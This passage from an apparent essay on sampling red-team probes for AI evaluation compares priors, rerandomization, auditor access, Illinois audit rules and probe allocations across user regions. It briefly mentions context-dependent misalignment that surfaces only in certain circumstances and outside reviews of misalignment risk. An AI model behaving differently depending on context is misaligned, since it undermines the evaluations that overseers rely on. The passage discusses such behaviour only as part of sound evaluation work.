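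A team can also publish its prior so that others can contest it. Recht (2025), in *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics*, argues that statistical rules, including Bayesian rules and randomized trials, are valuable in public decisions mainly because people agree on them before the data arrive. These rules force policymakers to state their models and what they value, so critics can dispute those specifics or propose a different rule. If a team writes "we assume that C fails 1% of the time because the previous model did", a critic can ask how many of that model's tests were in C.

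Publishing the prior doesn't settle the dispute. If C's true failure rate is 20%, and the developer starts with Beta(1, 99) while a critic starts with the uniform prior, their estimates will still differ by about 2 points after 900 probes of C. Neyman allocation would give C 900 probes only if the whole evaluation had about 75,000, so the choice of prior largely determines the reported rate. The people with the most at stake may be the least able to object. Few users who speak a small language will read a technical appendix in English, and those who know that the assistant works badly may have no way to tell the developer.

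A team can compromise between relying on its own prior and randomizing completely. *A Theory of Experimenters* also analyzes rerandomization, in which an experimenter draws several random assignments and keeps the one that best balances the groups. A red team could likewise draw ten random sets of probes and keep the set whose mix of topics is closest to real use. Banerjee and colleagues find that the protection against skeptical priors weakens only slowly as the number of draws increases. But if the experimenter keeps drawing until the balance is perfect, the design is effectively fixed and the protection is gone.

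*Balancing covariates in randomized experiments with the Gram–Schmidt Walk design* (Harshaw, Sävje and colleagues, 2021) offers a more direct way to control this trade-off. Its design for assigning treatments has a single setting that runs from full randomization to the closest balance the design can achieve. The setting limits the worst-case error, and the design balances the groups as well as it can within that limit. Both methods are for assigning treatments, so a red team would have to adapt them to select probes.

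### Developers, outside evaluators and auditors

By this reasoning, a developer should choose probes differently at different stages. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of the head of a privately held company deciding whether to adopt a new production technology. She has nobody else to convince and few data points, so she should learn as much as she can from each one. A developer testing an unfinished model is in much the same position and can reasonably follow its own prior. When the developer uses the results to reassure customers or a regulator, it has more reason to randomize because its audience is skeptical.

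An outside evaluator can represent that audience, but its influence depends on its access. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed Anthropic's case that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. They worked only from the company's internal report, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* describes their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions in response to its comments. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

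A reviewer in this position can challenge the developer's reasoning but can't probe areas the developer never examined, where it may have missed something. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that some forms of context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain circumstances, may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

METR had more access for a review published in November. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had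 already crossed an early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so they don't show how much the extra access changed METR's judgment.

Neither review was about ordinary failure rates in small regions. To measure those, the outside evaluator could draw the random probes itself. The developer would fix a list of prompts or a log of conversations, and the evaluator would then supply the random numbers used to select from it. Neither side could influence which items were drawn, but the developer would still control what was in the list or log.

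Auditors also need claims that they can check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies rarely make structured, standardized claims about safety that anyone could clearly verify or refute. She is concerned with the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled measurements. Claims about failure rates are easier to check. An auditor can verify a statement such as "we drew 100 random prompts in Swahili and 20 responses were failures" by inspecting the draw and relabeling the responses.

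Illinois will require audits of large developers starting January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that similar laws in California and New York don't require independent audits.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, requires a developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire a third party each year to judge whether it has substantially complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks and reports. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best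 practices" and describe its methods.

The Act has no rule on how to choose test prompts, and it doesn't require results by language or user group. A developer must list the languages its model supports, but it could list Swahili without testing the model in it. The required risk assessments wouldn't cover a thousand separate pieces of bad advice a day in region C, because they are limited to catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

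The Act could improve sampling indirectly. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for its first failure to follow its own framework and up to $3 million for later ones. If a developer promised in its framework to run a minimum number of random probes in every supported language, the auditor would have to check whether it had done so. But the Act doesn't require developers to make that promise.

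### Three objectives for the same budget

Whoever sets the rules must choose an objective, and each one favors different people. The table shows how a team could divide 1,000 probes among regions A, B and C if it knew their true failure rates well enough to plan, with standard errors in percentage points. For the worst-region objective, the team sends 50 probes to each region, sees that A's rate is much lower, and divides the remaining 850 between B and C.

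| Objective | Probes of A, B and C | Error for A | Error for B | Error for C | Error for the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | 759, 229, 12 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 11.5 | 0.52 |
| Overall rate, with at least 100 probes per region | 691, 209, 100 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.55 |
| Worst region | 50, 475, 475 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.79 |
| Equal precision in every region | 58, 471, 471 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.66 |

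A developer that wants one reliable headline figure gains most from the first objective, as do the users of A. The users of C lose, because twelve probes of C will show at most one failure 27% of the time, which would suggest a failure rate of 8% or less when the true rate is 20%.

The worst-region objective favors people in B and C but leaves everyone else worse off. The estimate of A's failure rate has a standard error as large as the rate itself, and because A accounts for nearly half of all failures, the developer can't forecast the total well either. The allocation here is close to the one for equal precision only because B and C fail equally often. If B failed less often than C, a team looking for the worst region would eventually stop probing B, and B's users would be worse off too.

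This objective also depends heavily on how the team draws its regions. Suppose it divides C into forty topics that all fail 20% of the time and sends 12 probes to each. There is a 54% chance that at least one topic will have six or more failures, an apparent rate of 50% or higher. The developer could then spend its repair budget on a topic that is no worse than the others.

Equal precision gives users of every region an equally reliable figure, but the evaluator would need about ten times as many probes to match the first objective's precision for the overall rate. The best allocation also depends on what "equal" means. If the team wants each standard error to be the same fraction of the region's failure rate, instead of the same number of percentage points, it should send 860 probes to A and 70 each to B and C.

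The quota in the second row cuts C's standard error by about two thirds and barely changes the error for the overall rate. The developer and the users of A and B lose very little, so with only a few small regions they have no strong reason to object. With fifty regions like C, however, the same quota would take 5,000 probes, and the team would have to raise its budget, accept smaller quotas or merge some of the regions.
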